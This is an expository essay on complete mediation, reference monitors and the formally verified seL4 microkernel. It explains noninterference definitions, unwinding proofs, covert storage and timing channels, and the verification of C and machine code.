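# Formally verified kernels and noninterference proofs as evidence that mediation can be complete

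## Complete mediation, the reference monitor and the verified kernel

Complete mediation is a design rule in computer security that requires a system to check, against current authority, every access to every protected object, such as a file, an area of memory, a device or another program. The component that makes these checks is called the reference monitor. In most computers it is the kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, which has full control of the hardware. Engineers have known the rule since the 1970s, but the operating systems in everyday use still break it. seL4, a small kernel developed by a research group in Sydney, is a leading candidate for a system that follows it, because its developers proved theorems about its code and checked the proofs by computer. The theorems matter beyond operating systems because some designs for controlling AI agents (programs that act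 through software tools on someone's behalf) also route every action through one checking component.

### The rule and its monitor

The standard wording of complete mediation comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule applies during startup, crash recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, since a check against the wrong identity is useless.

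The rule also casts doubt on the common practice of saving time by storing the results of permission checks for reuse. Suppose a program opens a file at nine o'clock, and the system stores the finding that it has permission. At five past nine the file's owner withdraws the permission. If the system still relies on the stored finding at ten past, the program reads a file that it no longer has any right to read, and no check visibly fails. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be skeptical of proposals to store results, but did not forbid them. They required the system to update every stored result whenever authority changes.

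The reference monitor is slightly older than this wording. Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, and it commissioned a panel to plan the research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's approach, a reference monitor that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in each cell.

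Anderson required any mechanism that implements the reference monitor concept to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) gives the smallness requirement a stricter reading, under which it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct. Because the mechanism must always be invoked, any programs that a system exempts from the check become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamper-proof and small.

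Anderson checked a mainframe of the day, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system, against these requirements. The hardware's bounds register kept a user's program inside its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system to read or write a disk, and most of GCOS III ran with the bounds check switched off. GCOS III could not itself serve as the monitor because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. Several teams had also deliberately broken into it. Anderson thought a similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

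### Four claims in one

The claim that a system's mediation is complete consists of four separate claims, and good evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

- No path avoids the check. GCOS III failed here, because a program could reach forbidden memory through an operating system that ran unchecked.
- The check decides correctly. A monitor that receives every request can still compare it with an out-of-date permission, or treat a request to write as a request to read.
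- Nothing can tamper with the check. An intruder who can overwrite the monitor's code, or its table of permissions, has no need to avoid it.
- The formal model contains every path that matters. Proofs concern a mathematical description of a machine. Suppose a disk controller in the real machine can write to memory without going through the processor, and the description leaves this out. A proof that no path avoids the check is then true of the description and false of the machine.

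Anderson's demands for constant invocation and tamper-proofing match two of these directly. His demand for smallness concerns how anyone could know that the mechanism works. No theorem inside the model can establish the claim about the model. Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, an introduction by one of the kernel's developers, accepts that a gap between mathematics and the physical world always remains, and counts it as an advantage of formal reasoning that one knows exactly what the gap is. "Exactly" is too strong, because a proof requires its makers to write down the assumptions they use but cannot list the hardware features they never thought to describe.

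Complete mediation also does not make a policy wise or control what people do with information after they have legitimately accessed it. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but should not pass it to a firm that prepares mailing lists. A monitor that checks every read of the income file cannot stop the adviser from later disclosing the income by telephone.

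### Kernel mode, microkernels and capabilities

The guarantee that ordinary programs cannot bypass the check begins in hardware. Saltzer and Schroeder explained it with a simple machine in which a special register holds the lowest address the running program may use and the size of its area. If the lowest address is 40,000 and the size is 10,000, the program can reach address 45,000, but the hardware blocks an attempt to reach 60,000. This protection fails if the program can change the register itself, so the processor has an additional bit that must be on for code to change the register. A user's program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the operating system at a planned entry point.

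Modern processors extend this scheme. Code with the privilege runs in kernel mode, and all other code runs in user mode. A program deliberately enters the kernel by making a system call. No mechanism confines an error in kernel-mode code, because that code can access the whole machine.

A microkernel is a response to that danger. It keeps only a few mechanisms in the kernel and runs device drivers, file systems and network software as ordinary programs in user mode. Heiser puts the Linux kernel at about 20 million lines of source code and a well-designed microkernel at about ten thousand. He also cites a study in which his own group estimated that a microkernel design would have eliminated 29% of the Linux compromises rated most severe, and reduced the severity of another 55% enough to lower their rating. The researchers have a stake in microkernels and were judging systems that nobody built,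 though the direction of the result is unsurprising.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, so its size depends on the claim as well as on the kernel. A smaller kernel shrinks it, but seldom to the kernel alone. For example, if an attacker takes over a file server running in user mode on a microkernel, the kernel keeps the damage from spreading to programs that do not depend on the server. But the server can still give one customer's files to another, so it belongs to the trusted computing base for any claim about the secrecy of those files.

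seL4 controls access with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token, held by the kernel for a program, that names one object and the rights the program has over it. Programs in seL4 can operate on a kernel object only by presenting a capability for it.

Suppose one program writes temperature readings into a page of memory (a fixed-size block) and a second program displays them. The display program has a read-only capability to that page. To use the page, it makes a system call and passes the capability's location in its own collection of capabilities. The kernel finds the capability and gives the program a read-only view of the page, even if the program requested a writable one. If the display program invents a location, the kernel finds no capability and rejects the call. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues explained in *seL4* (2013) that a program can fabricate an address but never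 a capability, because the kernel keeps capabilities in its own objects.

After that, the kernel does not check each read of the page. It has written the permission into a table, which the processor's memory hardware consults at every access. This is the kind of remembered result that worried Saltzer and Schroeder, and their condition applies. When the display program loses the capability, the kernel must also remove the table entry and any copy the processor has cached.

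Capabilities also let a designer build a separation kernel, which keeps partitions apart except for declared channels between them. A partition is a group of programs and kernel objects treated as one unit. If the temperature recorder is in one partition and the display is in another, the read-only page is a declared one-way channel. Traditional separation kernels typically offer no system calls after setup. In seL4, a single program starts with all the authority in the system, creates the partitions, distributes the capabilities and then destroys itself.

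This arrangement stops a regress. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how to tell whether a user named O'Hara might ever get access to some file X. Answering that means asking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara may change the list of those who have access, whether O'Hara may change the list of those who may change that list, and so on. If no partition can pass capabilities to another, the regress stops at the partition's edge. The seL4 developers call this property authority confinement, and they proved that suitable configurations have it.

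### Testing, proof and refinement

A tester runs a system on chosen inputs and checks the outputs, but those inputs are a tiny sample of the possible ones. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and at a billion tests a second, testing them all would take more than 580 years. A kernel is even harder to test exhaustively, because its response to a call also depends on earlier calls.

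Sampling a system's behavior gives even weaker evidence when the property being tested is security. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal an error that opens an unwanted path, because ordinary users do not try improper paths. Anderson knew of no "tiger team" hired to attack the military systems of the time that had failed to break in, and he concluded that such a failure would show only that the system's security was unknown.

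A proof covers every behaviour of a model, including the ones that nobody thought to try. A kernel proof is far too long for people to check unaided, so researchers use a proof assistant, a program that checks each step against the rules of logic while a person states the theorem and guides the argument. The seL4 developers used Isabelle/HOL. A core of a few tens of thousands of lines checks all its proofs, so most of the program could contain mistakes without letting a false theorem through. Researchers have also applied the method well beyond kernels. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys machine-checked security results for systems including a smart-card chip, web browsers and a conference management system.

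The link between a model and actual code is refinement. The developers write an abstract specification of what the kernel may do, and they also translate its C code into logic. Both become machines that move from state to state. Write exec(M, s, t) for the set of states that machine M can reach from starting state s by a sequence of steps t. The code C refines the specification A when

exec(C, s, t) ⊆ exec(A, s, t) for every s and every t.

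The specification then allows everything the code can do. For example, if the specification lets the kernel put a new object into any free slot and the code always picks the lowest-numbered free one, the code refines the specification. If the code picked an occupied slot in some rare case, the proof would fail and the developers would find the error. Any property of states that holds in every behaviour of the specification therefore holds in every behaviour of the code, so researchers can prove it about the specification, which takes much less work. Murray and colleagues estimated that this reduced the work in their own case by a factor of about ten.

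Refinement does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose the specification lets the kernel choose any free slot, and the code picks the lowest free slot when a secret bit is 0 and the next free slot when it is 1. The code still refines the specification, but anyone who can see which slot the kernel chose learns the secret. Barthe notes that the classic notion of refinement fails to preserve security properties for this sort of reason. Murray and colleagues had to work with a form of noninterference (the property that a secret makes no difference to what an outsider observes) that refinement preserves.

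### Existence and the particular case

One useful system with complete mediation is enough to show that it is achievable, but showing that a particular computer has it requires evidence about that computer. The example must be useful because a machine that runs a single program and shares nothing obeys the rule trivially. In 1975, whether complete mediation was achievable was an open question. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one knew how to build a system without flaws, and they offered their eight principles as a way to reduce their number.

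A proof about seL4 can largely settle whether complete mediation is possible, but a claim about a particular system needs evidence about that system, including its hardware, its configuration and every program in it that holds dangerous authority. Anderson's plan already made this distinction, since it called for certifying the model first and then each system built from it. The owner of a product that contains seL4 therefore still has to find out how its builders distributed the capabilities.

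Attempts at a proof began in the 1970s. Feiertag and Neumann described the Provably Secure Operating System (PSOS) in 1979, and a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked on a verified kernel for Unix called UCLA Secure Unix. Neither project completed a proof covering all the code of a working kernel. For a long time, most people in the field thought such proofs were infeasible. Murray and colleagues pointed out that even the strictest grades of Common Criteria, an international scheme for security certification, did not require them.

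Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) reported what was, to their knowledge, the first formal proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. It shows that the C code of seL4 always follows its specification, if the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware are correct. Heiser gives the length of the proof at that time as 200,000 lines. The proof bears most directly on whether the check decides as its designers specified. Whether the kernel also keeps secrets is a separate question, and proving anything about it first requires a precise definition of a leak.

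## What noninterference means and how it is proved

A reference monitor can check every access correctly and still let a secret out. Suppose a kernel runs a payroll program and a weather program as separate partitions, and the policy forbids information to pass between them in either direction. The payroll program holds a secret bit. Both programs may request memory from a shared pool of 10 blocks, all free at the start. An attacker has planted code in the payroll program and also controls the weather program. The planted code requests all 10 blocks if the bit is 1 and none if it is 0. The weather program then requests one block. A refusal means the bit is 1, and a grant means it is 0. The programs can return their blocks and repeat the process for the next bit, so 256 rounds can leak a 256-bit encryption key.

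Every access in this attack is legitimate, since both programs had authority to request blocks and neither touched the other's memory. The secret traveled through the number of free blocks, which is kernel bookkeeping that nobody lists as a protected object. Such an unintended flow of information through stored state is called a storage channel. *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*, by Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, compares the security theorems behind eleven verified systems and uses a shared memory allocator as an example of what a definition of secrecy has to rule out.

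Access-control models have had the same gap. Bell and La Padula's model, the most influential of them, included rules for changing permissions, and two of those rules allowed secrets to leak. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, explained that the leaks were possible because the monitor's own tables were not objects in the model, so the model placed no limit on information that passed through them.

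### Comparing two runs

In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined noninterference by what an observer can tell apart, regardless of how a system enforces security. The definition compares any run of the system with the same run after deleting every action by partitions that must not influence the observer. If the observer ever gets different answers from the two runs, information has leaked.

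Rushby's notation makes this exact. A system is a machine that starts in state s₀. An action a, such as a system call, moves the machine from state s to state step(s, a) and returns output(s, a) to the partition that performed it, written dom(a). For a sequence of actions α, run(s, α) is the state that the machine reaches from s. The policy is a relation between partitions, where u ⇝ v means that information may flow from u to v, and u ⇝ u always holds. Finally, purge(α, v) is what remains of α after deleting every action by a partition u for which u ⇝ v does not hold. The system is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

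output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a).

In the shared pool, let α be the payroll program's request for 10 blocks and a be the weather program's request for one. On the left-hand side, α has emptied the pool, and the answer to a is "refused". On the right-hand side, the purge deletes the only action in α, because the payroll program may not inform the weather program. The pool is still full, and the answer is "granted". The two sides differ, so the system is insecure.

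Only one of the two runs happens. The refusal that the weather program receives is unremarkable by itself, since any busy machine can run out of memory. Barthe classes noninterference as a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs rather than of single runs, so a monitor that watches one run cannot tell whether a refusal gives away a secret.

The equation rules out tampering as well as spying. If the weather program must not influence the payroll program, deleting the weather program's actions must leave the payroll program's answers unchanged.

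### Flows that must pass through a filter

Purging suits transitive policies, in which u may inform w whenever u may inform v and v may inform w. Rushby proved that these are exactly the policies that a system of clearance labels, like the military's, can express.

Many systems need a different kind of policy. Consider a mailbox of private letters, a filter that decides which letters may go out, and a connection to the internet. The policy contains mailbox ⇝ filter and filter ⇝ internet, but not mailbox ⇝ internet. Under the purge definition, no working version of this system counts as secure. When the mailbox passes a letter to the filter and the filter sends it out, the purge for the internet deletes the mailbox's action but keeps the filter's. The filter then has nothing to send in the purged run, so the internet's observations differ between the two runs. Adding mailbox ⇝ internet to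 the policy removes this violation, but it also allows the mailbox to bypass the filter.

Rushby adopted a definition from earlier work by Haigh and Young, now known as intransitive noninterference. It deletes an action only if no later chain of permitted flows could have carried its effects to the observer. The function sources(α, u) collects the partitions that may inform u, directly or through others, in the course of α. One computes it from the end of the sequence backwards:

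sources(empty, u) = {u}

sources(a·α, u) = sources(α, u) ∪ {dom(a)} if dom(a) ⇝ v for some v in sources(α, u), and sources(α, u) otherwise.

The new purge, ipurge, keeps the first action a of a sequence a·α (a followed by α) only if dom(a) belongs to sources(a·α, u). The security equation is the same except that ipurge replaces purge.

Suppose the mailbox hands over letter 1, the filter acts, and the mailbox hands over letter 2. The purge works backward through these actions, starting with the set {internet}. The mailbox may not inform the internet directly, so the purge deletes the handover of letter 2 and leaves the set unchanged. The filter may inform the internet, so its action stays and the set becomes {internet, filter}. The mailbox may inform the filter, so the handover of letter 1 stays too. Information about letter 1 may therefore reach the internet, but the internet's view must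 be the same as if letter 2 had never been handed over.

This definition still allows more than it appears to. In a system with two mailboxes, each with its own filter that may send to the internet, ipurge keeps every earlier action of both mailboxes once both filters have acted. The system could then reveal to the internet which mailbox passed its letter to its filter first, information that neither filter had, and still satisfy the equation.

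Experts have repeatedly made mistakes in this area. Rushby reported that Goguen and Meseguer's own first method for such policies was incorrect, and he argued that Haigh and Young's proof method was probably wrong or of very narrow use. Because of this history, he wrote out his own proof in detail and had a verification program check it. People still have to judge whether the definition captures what they mean by a leak, because a machine can check only the steps from the definition to the theorem.

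### Hiding contents but not activity

The purge definitions treat secrets as things that a partition does. Often the secret is data that is already there, and nobody minds if others know that a program ran. For this case von Oheimb, in *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004), introduced nonleakage. It compares two starting states under one sequence of actions, where the purge definitions compare two sequences from one starting state. Write alike(u, s, t) when states s and t look the same to partition u. A system satisfies nonleakage if, for every sequence α, every partition u and all states s and t,

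alike(v, s, t) for every v in sources(α, u) implies that u observes the same in run(s, α) and run(t, α).

Data held by partitions outside sources(α, u) can then vary freely without affecting what u observes.

Suppose the attacker's code is replaced with an honest payroll job that takes three blocks whenever it runs, whatever the secret bit. The purge definition rejects this system because deleting the job's action leaves 10 free blocks instead of seven, which the weather program can detect by requesting eight. Nonleakage accepts it because two states that differ only in the secret bit both lead to seven free blocks. The weather program can detect that the payroll job ran, but it gets no information about the bit. Nelson and colleagues recommend noninterference for systems that must hide what others have done, and nonleakage for systems that protect data but not facts about how it is handled,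 such as how much memory a program has allocated.

Nonleakage can miss a real leak if the modeler puts the secret in the wrong place. In the original attack, the payroll program requests 10 blocks or none depending on the secret bit. If the model treats a request as an action that arrives from outside, nonleakage compares only runs with identical requests, so the pool passes even though the bit leaks. To catch the leak, the model has to include the payroll program and its bit in the state, with an action that means only "the payroll program takes its turn". Two states with different bits then lead to different numbers of free blocks, and the pool fails. The seL4 model works this way, with unlabeled steps and a state that encodes everything about each step. Murray and colleagues proved a variant of nonleakage because seL4 runs its partitions on a fixed schedule, so the number of turns each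 has had is not secret.

Von Oheimb applied nonleakage to the Infineon SLE66, a smart-card processor. An earlier formal analysis had counted a secret as revealed only if its value appeared on the chip's external interface, so it missed partial and indirect leaks. Using nonleakage, he showed that no secret information escaped, even in part, apart from a few exceptions found during the proof. The chip could reveal one encrypted secret or its encryption key, but never both, because it locked itself after revealing either one. Outsiders could also find out which secret functions were available. The proof depends on an axiom that the chip's functions do not leak data themselves, which von Oheimb needed because the model left those functions largely unspecified.

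### Proving it one step at a time

All these definitions concern every possible sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. An unwinding condition is a condition on single steps that implies the property for whole runs. The person doing the proof first decides which parts of the state each partition sees, which settles when two states are alike to it. Rushby's theorem then requires three conditions, for all states s and t, every action a and every partition u:

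- Output consistency: if alike(dom(a), s, t), then output(s, a) = output(t, a). States that look the same to a partition give it the same answers.
- Weak step consistency: if alike(u, s, t) and alike(dom(a), s, t), then alike(u, step(s, a), step(t, a)). What u sees after a step depends only on what u and the acting partition saw before it.
- Local respect: if dom(a) ⇝ u does not hold, then alike(u, s, step(s, a)). An action makes no visible difference to a partition that it must not inform.

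The proof that these conditions imply the security equation compares a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged sequence. Both start in s₀, so they look alike to the observer and to every partition that might later pass information to it. Local respect ensures that they still look alike to all these partitions after a deleted action, and weak step consistency ensures the same after an action that both runs perform. Output consistency then ensures that the observer gets the same answers at the end of both runs. Weak step consistency includes the condition on the acting partition to allow for filters. When the filter sends letter 1, what the internet sees next depends on something that only the filter could see before.

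A state of the shared pool is a pair (p, w), where p and w are the numbers of blocks that the payroll and weather programs hold, and 10 − p − w blocks are free. If the weather program's view contains only w, the states (0, 0) and (10, 0) look the same to it, but its request for one block succeeds in the first and fails in the second, which violates output consistency. Its view must therefore also include the number of free blocks. Output consistency then holds, but local respect fails when the payroll program requests 10 blocks, because the number of free blocks drops from 10 to zero. This changes the weather program's view, and the payroll program must not pass information to the weather program.

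A different choice of views would not make the shared pool satisfy the conditions. Rushby proved that any system secure under the purge definition has some choice of views that satisfies the conditions, so if no choice works, the leak is real. *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in the group behind the seL4 proofs, also gives conditions for its own version of the property that hold exactly when the property does.

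Giving each program a fixed quota of five blocks removes interference through the pool. If the weather program holds w blocks, the kernel grants its request for n more exactly when w + n ≤ 5, and it applies the same rule to the payroll program. In this example, the weather program can see only w.

Output consistency holds because the answer depends only on w and n. A payroll request changes p and leaves w alone, so local respect holds. Weak step consistency holds because the new value of w depends only on the old value and the request. The same argument with the roles exchanged applies to the payroll program. Together, these arguments prove noninterference for runs of every length.

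The repair can leave memory unused, because the weather program cannot have a sixth block even when the payroll program is idle. Any scheme for lending out idle blocks would make the kernel's answer depend on p again and reopen the channel. According to Nelson and colleagues, the verified kernel CertiKOS makes a similar tradeoff. It divides memory among processes in advance, and a process that starts another must supply the memory from its own quota.

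Unwinding also shows what a reference monitor would have to check to keep secrets. Rushby divided the state into named storage locations and gave each partition a set of locations it may observe and a set it may alter. He assumed that an action's output and any new values it writes depend only on locations the acting partition may observe, and that an action changes only locations the partition may alter. Under these assumptions, the system is secure in the intransitive sense if the policy has u ⇝ v whenever u may alter a location that v may observe. So complete mediation implies secrecy, provided it covers every location, including the kernel's own records.

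The shared pool violates that proviso, because the number of free blocks is a location that the payroll program alters and the weather program's answers depend on. Rushby's result also assumes that the table of permissions never changes. Where programs can alter permissions, as they can in seL4, he advised checking each such operation directly against the unwinding conditions.

### Choices that a specification leaves open

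Refinement can destroy noninterference even when the programmer means no harm. Suppose the kernel with quotas also reports the number, from 1 to 10, of each block it hands over, and the specification lets it hand over any free block. The payroll program takes five blocks or none, depending on its bit. Either way, the weather program could get any block from 1 to 10, because the specification also leaves open which blocks the payroll program received. The possible outcomes therefore reveal nothing about the bit. Now suppose a programmer writes code that always hands over the free block with the lowest number. This code refines the specification, but the weather program now gets block 1 if the payroll program took nothing and block 6 if it took five.

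The remedy is a stricter definition that requires all possible outcomes to look alike. In the version Murray and colleagues used for seL4, s and t are two starting states that look the same to every partition that may inform partition u. Every state the system can reach from s in n steps must then look the same to u as every state it can reach from t in n steps. Refinement preserves this property because the code's outcomes are a subset of the specification's, so if every pair of outcomes in the specification looks alike, every pair in the code does too.

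When t equals s, this stricter definition requires any two outcomes from the same state to look alike, so the specification may not leave open any choice that a user can see. The block allocator fails this requirement because the same request in the same state can return either block 1 or block 6. Its specification has to fix the choice, for example by reserving blocks 1 to 5 for the payroll program and 6 to 10 for the weather program, and by handing out the lowest free number in the caller's range. Murray and colleagues found several points where the C code made a user-visible choice by reading kernel data that the specification did not mention. They treated each case as a potential storage channel and rewrote the specification to settle the choice, but left open choices that no user could see.

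A refinement proof can also fail to preserve secrecy if it compares too little. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, described a kernel whose threads send messages to one another's queues. In the specification, the kernel silently discards a message if the queue is full. The code returns an error instead, so the sender learns that the receiver's queue is full, which the policy forbids. A refinement proof that compares only the contents of the queues accepts this code.

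Noninterference is harder to prove when code runs on several processors. If the code adds one to a counter of attempted messages before it checks the policy, and subtracts one after a refusal, the counter ends where it began, but a thread on another processor can read it in between. Sun and colleagues therefore match each visible step of the code with a step of the specification that the policy treats the same way. They applied the method to the messaging part of ARINC 653, a safety standard for partitioned operating systems, and found that two covert channels known from the single-core version also exist in the multicore version.

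### What the definitions leave out

A declassifier is a trusted component, like the mail filter, that may pass chosen information from a secret partition to a less secret one. Intransitive noninterference guarantees that private letters reach the internet only through the filter, but this holds even if the filter forwards every letter unread. Rushby's example was an encryption device that receives messages and sends them to a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, and the header, which the network must be able to read, passes through a bypass. His policy lets information reach the network only through these two components, and he called specifying what they must do "a separate problem". A bypass that copied the body of every message into the header would satisfy the policy.

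Roscoe and Goldsmith took faulty declassifiers as evidence that a definition based on purging cannot express what people want. Von Oheimb replied that the problems in their examples came at least partly from mistakes in the components they had assumed. He is right that a rule about which partitions may communicate does not restrict what they communicate. The noninterference theorem therefore does not show that the declassifier behaves properly, and someone must establish that separately.

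Nelson and colleagues found that teams handle declassification in different ways. The proof for Ironclad, a set of verified applications, shows that the declassifier's input depends only on public input, and that the final output depends only on public input and what the declassifier releases. A separate proof shows that the declassifier itself is correct. The theorem for the SFSCQ file system makes an exception for the operation that transfers a file to a new owner, and anyone who relies on the theorem has to examine that exception. Even a correct declassifier can leak more than its owner expects. If a filter releases only "yes" or "no", each message still carries one bit, so code planted in the mailbox can send out a secret over a thousand harmless-looking answers.

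All the definitions also depend on what the model counts as an observation. In the pool with reserved blocks, suppose the kernel serves each request by searching one list of free blocks, in numerical order, until it finds a block reserved for the caller. The weather program's search is shorter when the payroll program has taken its five blocks. The weather program receives the same answers either way, and all the unwinding conditions hold, but it can infer the secret bit if it has a clock. This is a timing channel, an unintended flow of information through the time an operation takes.

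If the modeler added elapsed time to the output, output consistency would fail, revealing the leak. Doing so would require a reliable model of how long each step takes on real hardware. Murray and colleagues did not model time explicitly, and Sun and colleagues left timing out of what a thread can observe, so their theorems hold whether or not a timing channel exists.

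## The seL4 proofs of correct code and of integrity

We learn little about a kernel from a theorem about a model of it if the kernel's code departs from the model, so the seL4 developers began with the code. In 2009 they finished a proof that the C code follows its specification. In 2011 they proved that programs can change only what they have authority to change, and in 2013 a further proof connected the C code to the machine code that the processor runs.

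### Three descriptions of one kernel

The developers described the kernel at three levels of detail and proved that each lower level refines the one above it. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the levels with the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which thread runs next. A thread is one running sequence of instructions, and a program can have several.

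- The abstract specification describes what each system call does, down to the format of its arguments and error reports, but leaves out how the kernel does it. Its scheduler may choose any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.
- The executable specification adds algorithms and data structures. Its scheduler keeps a queue of threads for each priority and searches the queues from the highest priority down.
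- The C code carries out the same search with arrays and pointers.

The executable specification began as a prototype in Haskell, a functional programming language. The designers could run test programs on the prototype with simulated hardware, and a tool translated it into Isabelle. The designers then rewrote the prototype by hand in C, because Haskell programs depend on a support system that is much larger than the kernel and would be hard to verify.

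The team needed an exact meaning for C code before they could prove anything about it. Their model treats memory as a function from addresses to bytes. A pointer in this model might point at anything, so the proof must show that each use of one is safe. The programmers also avoided some C features that make proofs harder, such as goto statements.

The proofs use a technique known as forward simulation. Write R(σ, s) when a state σ of the more abstract description matches a state s of the more detailed one. The developers showed, for every kind of step, that

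if R(σ, s) and the detailed machine can step from s to s′, then the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′).

Applying this repeatedly gives refinement for runs of any length.

Suppose threads X and Y are ready to run, and X has the higher priority. The executable specification searches its queues and chooses X. The abstract specification may choose X, Y or the idle thread, so it allows this choice. This argument assumes that every queue entry is a thread. If an entry pointed to a page of some program's data, the kernel would read those bytes as if they described a thread. The developers therefore had to prove this as an invariant, a property that holds before and after every system call. One stray write in kernel code unrelated to scheduling could corrupt a queue, so they had to check all the kernel's operations against the invariant. They proved more than 150 invariants,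 which took about 80% of the effort on the step from the abstract to the executable specification.

The model lets user-mode programs do anything to the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the hardware, the assembly code and the startup code work correctly, the kernel never crashes, loops forever or follows a null pointer. A program cannot subvert it with malformed arguments or a buffer overflow, in which too much input overwrites neighboring memory.

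Functional correctness supports the claim that the check decides correctly, meaning as the specification prescribes. It also supports the claim that nothing can tamper with the check, because it rules out memory errors in kernel code, and exploiting these is a standard way to tamper. It cannot show that the specification itself is secure. If the specification let every program read every page, code that followed it would too.

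### Effort, cost and defects

Published figures for the effort differ because they count different things. Klein and colleagues gave the following breakdown in 2014.

| Work | Person-years | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Building the kernel | 2.2 | Haskell prototype (2) and C code (0.2) |
| Functional correctness | 20.5 | Reusable tools and frameworks (9), writing the two specifications (0.5), proofs specific to seL4 (11) |
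| Binary verification | about 2 | Two people working part of their time over 20 months |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 | 7.4 person-months, from a week-by-week count |

The figure of 11 person-years for the correctness proof therefore leaves out the tools, while the figure of 22.7 also includes building the kernel. The developers estimated that a team building and verifying a new kernel with the same methods would need 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, but they already knew those methods well.

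Klein and colleagues (2009) cited an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line of code for certification at the second-highest level of Common Criteria, which would come to $87 million for seL4. Five years later they corrected the $10,000 figure, an "embarrassing typo", to $1,000. Their own cost was $362 per line for the full 22.7 person-years. Verification still comes out cheaper, but by a factor of about three instead of nearly 30, and the comparison is between the cost of one kernel and a rule of thumb.

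The proof has also grown. In 2009 it had 200,000 lines, including libraries and automatically generated parts. About 110,000 of those lines connected the two specifications, and about 55,000 connected the executable specification to the C code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications together had reached 480,000 lines. In *The seL4 Verification Journey*, Andronick (2022) put the total at more than a million lines. By then the proofs covered more properties and more types of processor.

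Connecting the two specifications led to about 300 changes in the abstract one and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs, such as missing checks on input from user programs, and the rest made the proof easier. Before the work on the C code started in earnest, student projects and an effort to port the kernel to Intel processors had uncovered 16 defects in the code. The proof uncovered another 144, mostly typing mistakes and misreadings of the specification. In one case, an interrupt controller returned 0xFF when no interrupt was active. Most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one piece of code compared the value with zero. Many of the defects could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

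The ratio of 144 to 16 makes testing look worse than it is, because nobody had systematically tested the C code. But the developers found a surprising number of simple typing mistakes in the executable specification, which they considered relatively well tested.

Changes to the kernel require changes to the proof, and the amount of proof work is hard to predict from the size of the code change. One new system call, which combined a short sequence of existing calls, took a day to design and build and less than a week to verify. Reply capabilities, single-use tokens that let a server answer the program that called it, added less than 5% to the code but needed about a person-year of proof work. The kernel creates and deletes these tokens in the middle of other operations, which broke several invariants.

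The seL4 Foundation, which now oversees the kernel, reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Its *seL4 Proofs* also lists defects found elsewhere, in assumptions about hardware and the compiler, in the startup code, and in unverified versions of the kernel such as the multicore one. The record is good evidence that the proof checker and the C proof are sound, but weaker evidence about whole systems, because the count of defects in verified code excludes failures caused by wrong assumptions about the hardware.

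### From C code to machine code

The 2009 theorem applied to the kernel's C code, not to the machine code that the processor runs. The GCC compiler translates each C function, and a linker joins the results into one file. An error in either program could make the kernel behave incorrectly even if its C code is correct. The compiler might also interpret some C construct differently from the tool that translated the code into Isabelle, and the proof would then describe a different program from the one that runs.

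The team tried CompCert, a C compiler with its own proof of correctness. The first verified kernel they built with it crashed because their linker instructions relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. The team also understood CompCert's theorem to apply only to code that obeys the C standard, which seL4 deliberately breaks when it converts integers into pointers to handle page tables.

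Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, left the compiler alone and checked its output. They worked through the kernel one function at a time:

1. They took a formal model of the Arm instruction set, which its makers had tested extensively against real chips. A tool used the model to turn a function's machine code into a mathematical description of what that code does.
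2. Other tools translated this description and the C meaning of the same function into one simple common language.
3. Automatic solvers, programs that search for values making a logical formula true, looked for any case in which the machine code does something that the C code does not allow. For loops, the tool looked for points at which the two versions could stay in step and proved by induction that they did.

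Suppose a C function doubles an unsigned 32-bit number, and the compiler replaces the multiplication with an instruction that shifts every bit one place to the left. The solver looks for a number x where the two results differ and finds none, so the function passes. If the instruction shifted the bits two places instead, the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 1.

The method handled every function in the original C proof when GCC 4.5.1 compiled the kernel at its first level of optimization. Like the C proof, it left out the assembly routines and the direct accesses to control hardware. At the second level, which engineers normally use to build the kernel, the method handled 214 of 266 functions by 2014. The system calls that the team timed took between 15% and 38% more processor cycles at the first level than at the second.

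A function that GCC translates wrongly now fails the check, so nobody needs to trust GCC or the linker. Nor does anyone need to trust the tool that carried the C code into Isabelle, because the machine code has to match the C meaning that the tool produced there. The theorem instead depends on the checking tool, the solvers and the model of the instruction set. The solvers are large programs without the small trusted core that Isabelle has. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, a 2014 follow-up, therefore aimed to repeat the solvers' work with more dependable tools.

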